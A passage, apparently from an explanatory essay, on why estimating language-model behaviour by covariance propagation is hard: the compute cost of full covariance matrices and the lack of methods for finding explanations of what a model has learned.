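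Compute would also be a problem. On a text of 1,000 tokens, covariance propagation would need to track how each activation varies with every other activation, including those at other positions. If each position has 4,096 activations, the full covariance matrix for one layer has about 17 trillion entries. An estimator would need to leave most of them out, and deciding which are safe to omit requires knowing something about what the model has learned.

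That knowledge would have to come from an explanation, and nobody has a method for finding one. The 432-parameter network has a known input distribution, a precisely defined task and weights that fit on a page, yet its explanation remains incomplete. A language model with a billion parameters is more than two million times as large, and no formula describes its input text. The closest experiment so far is Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs of small transformers.
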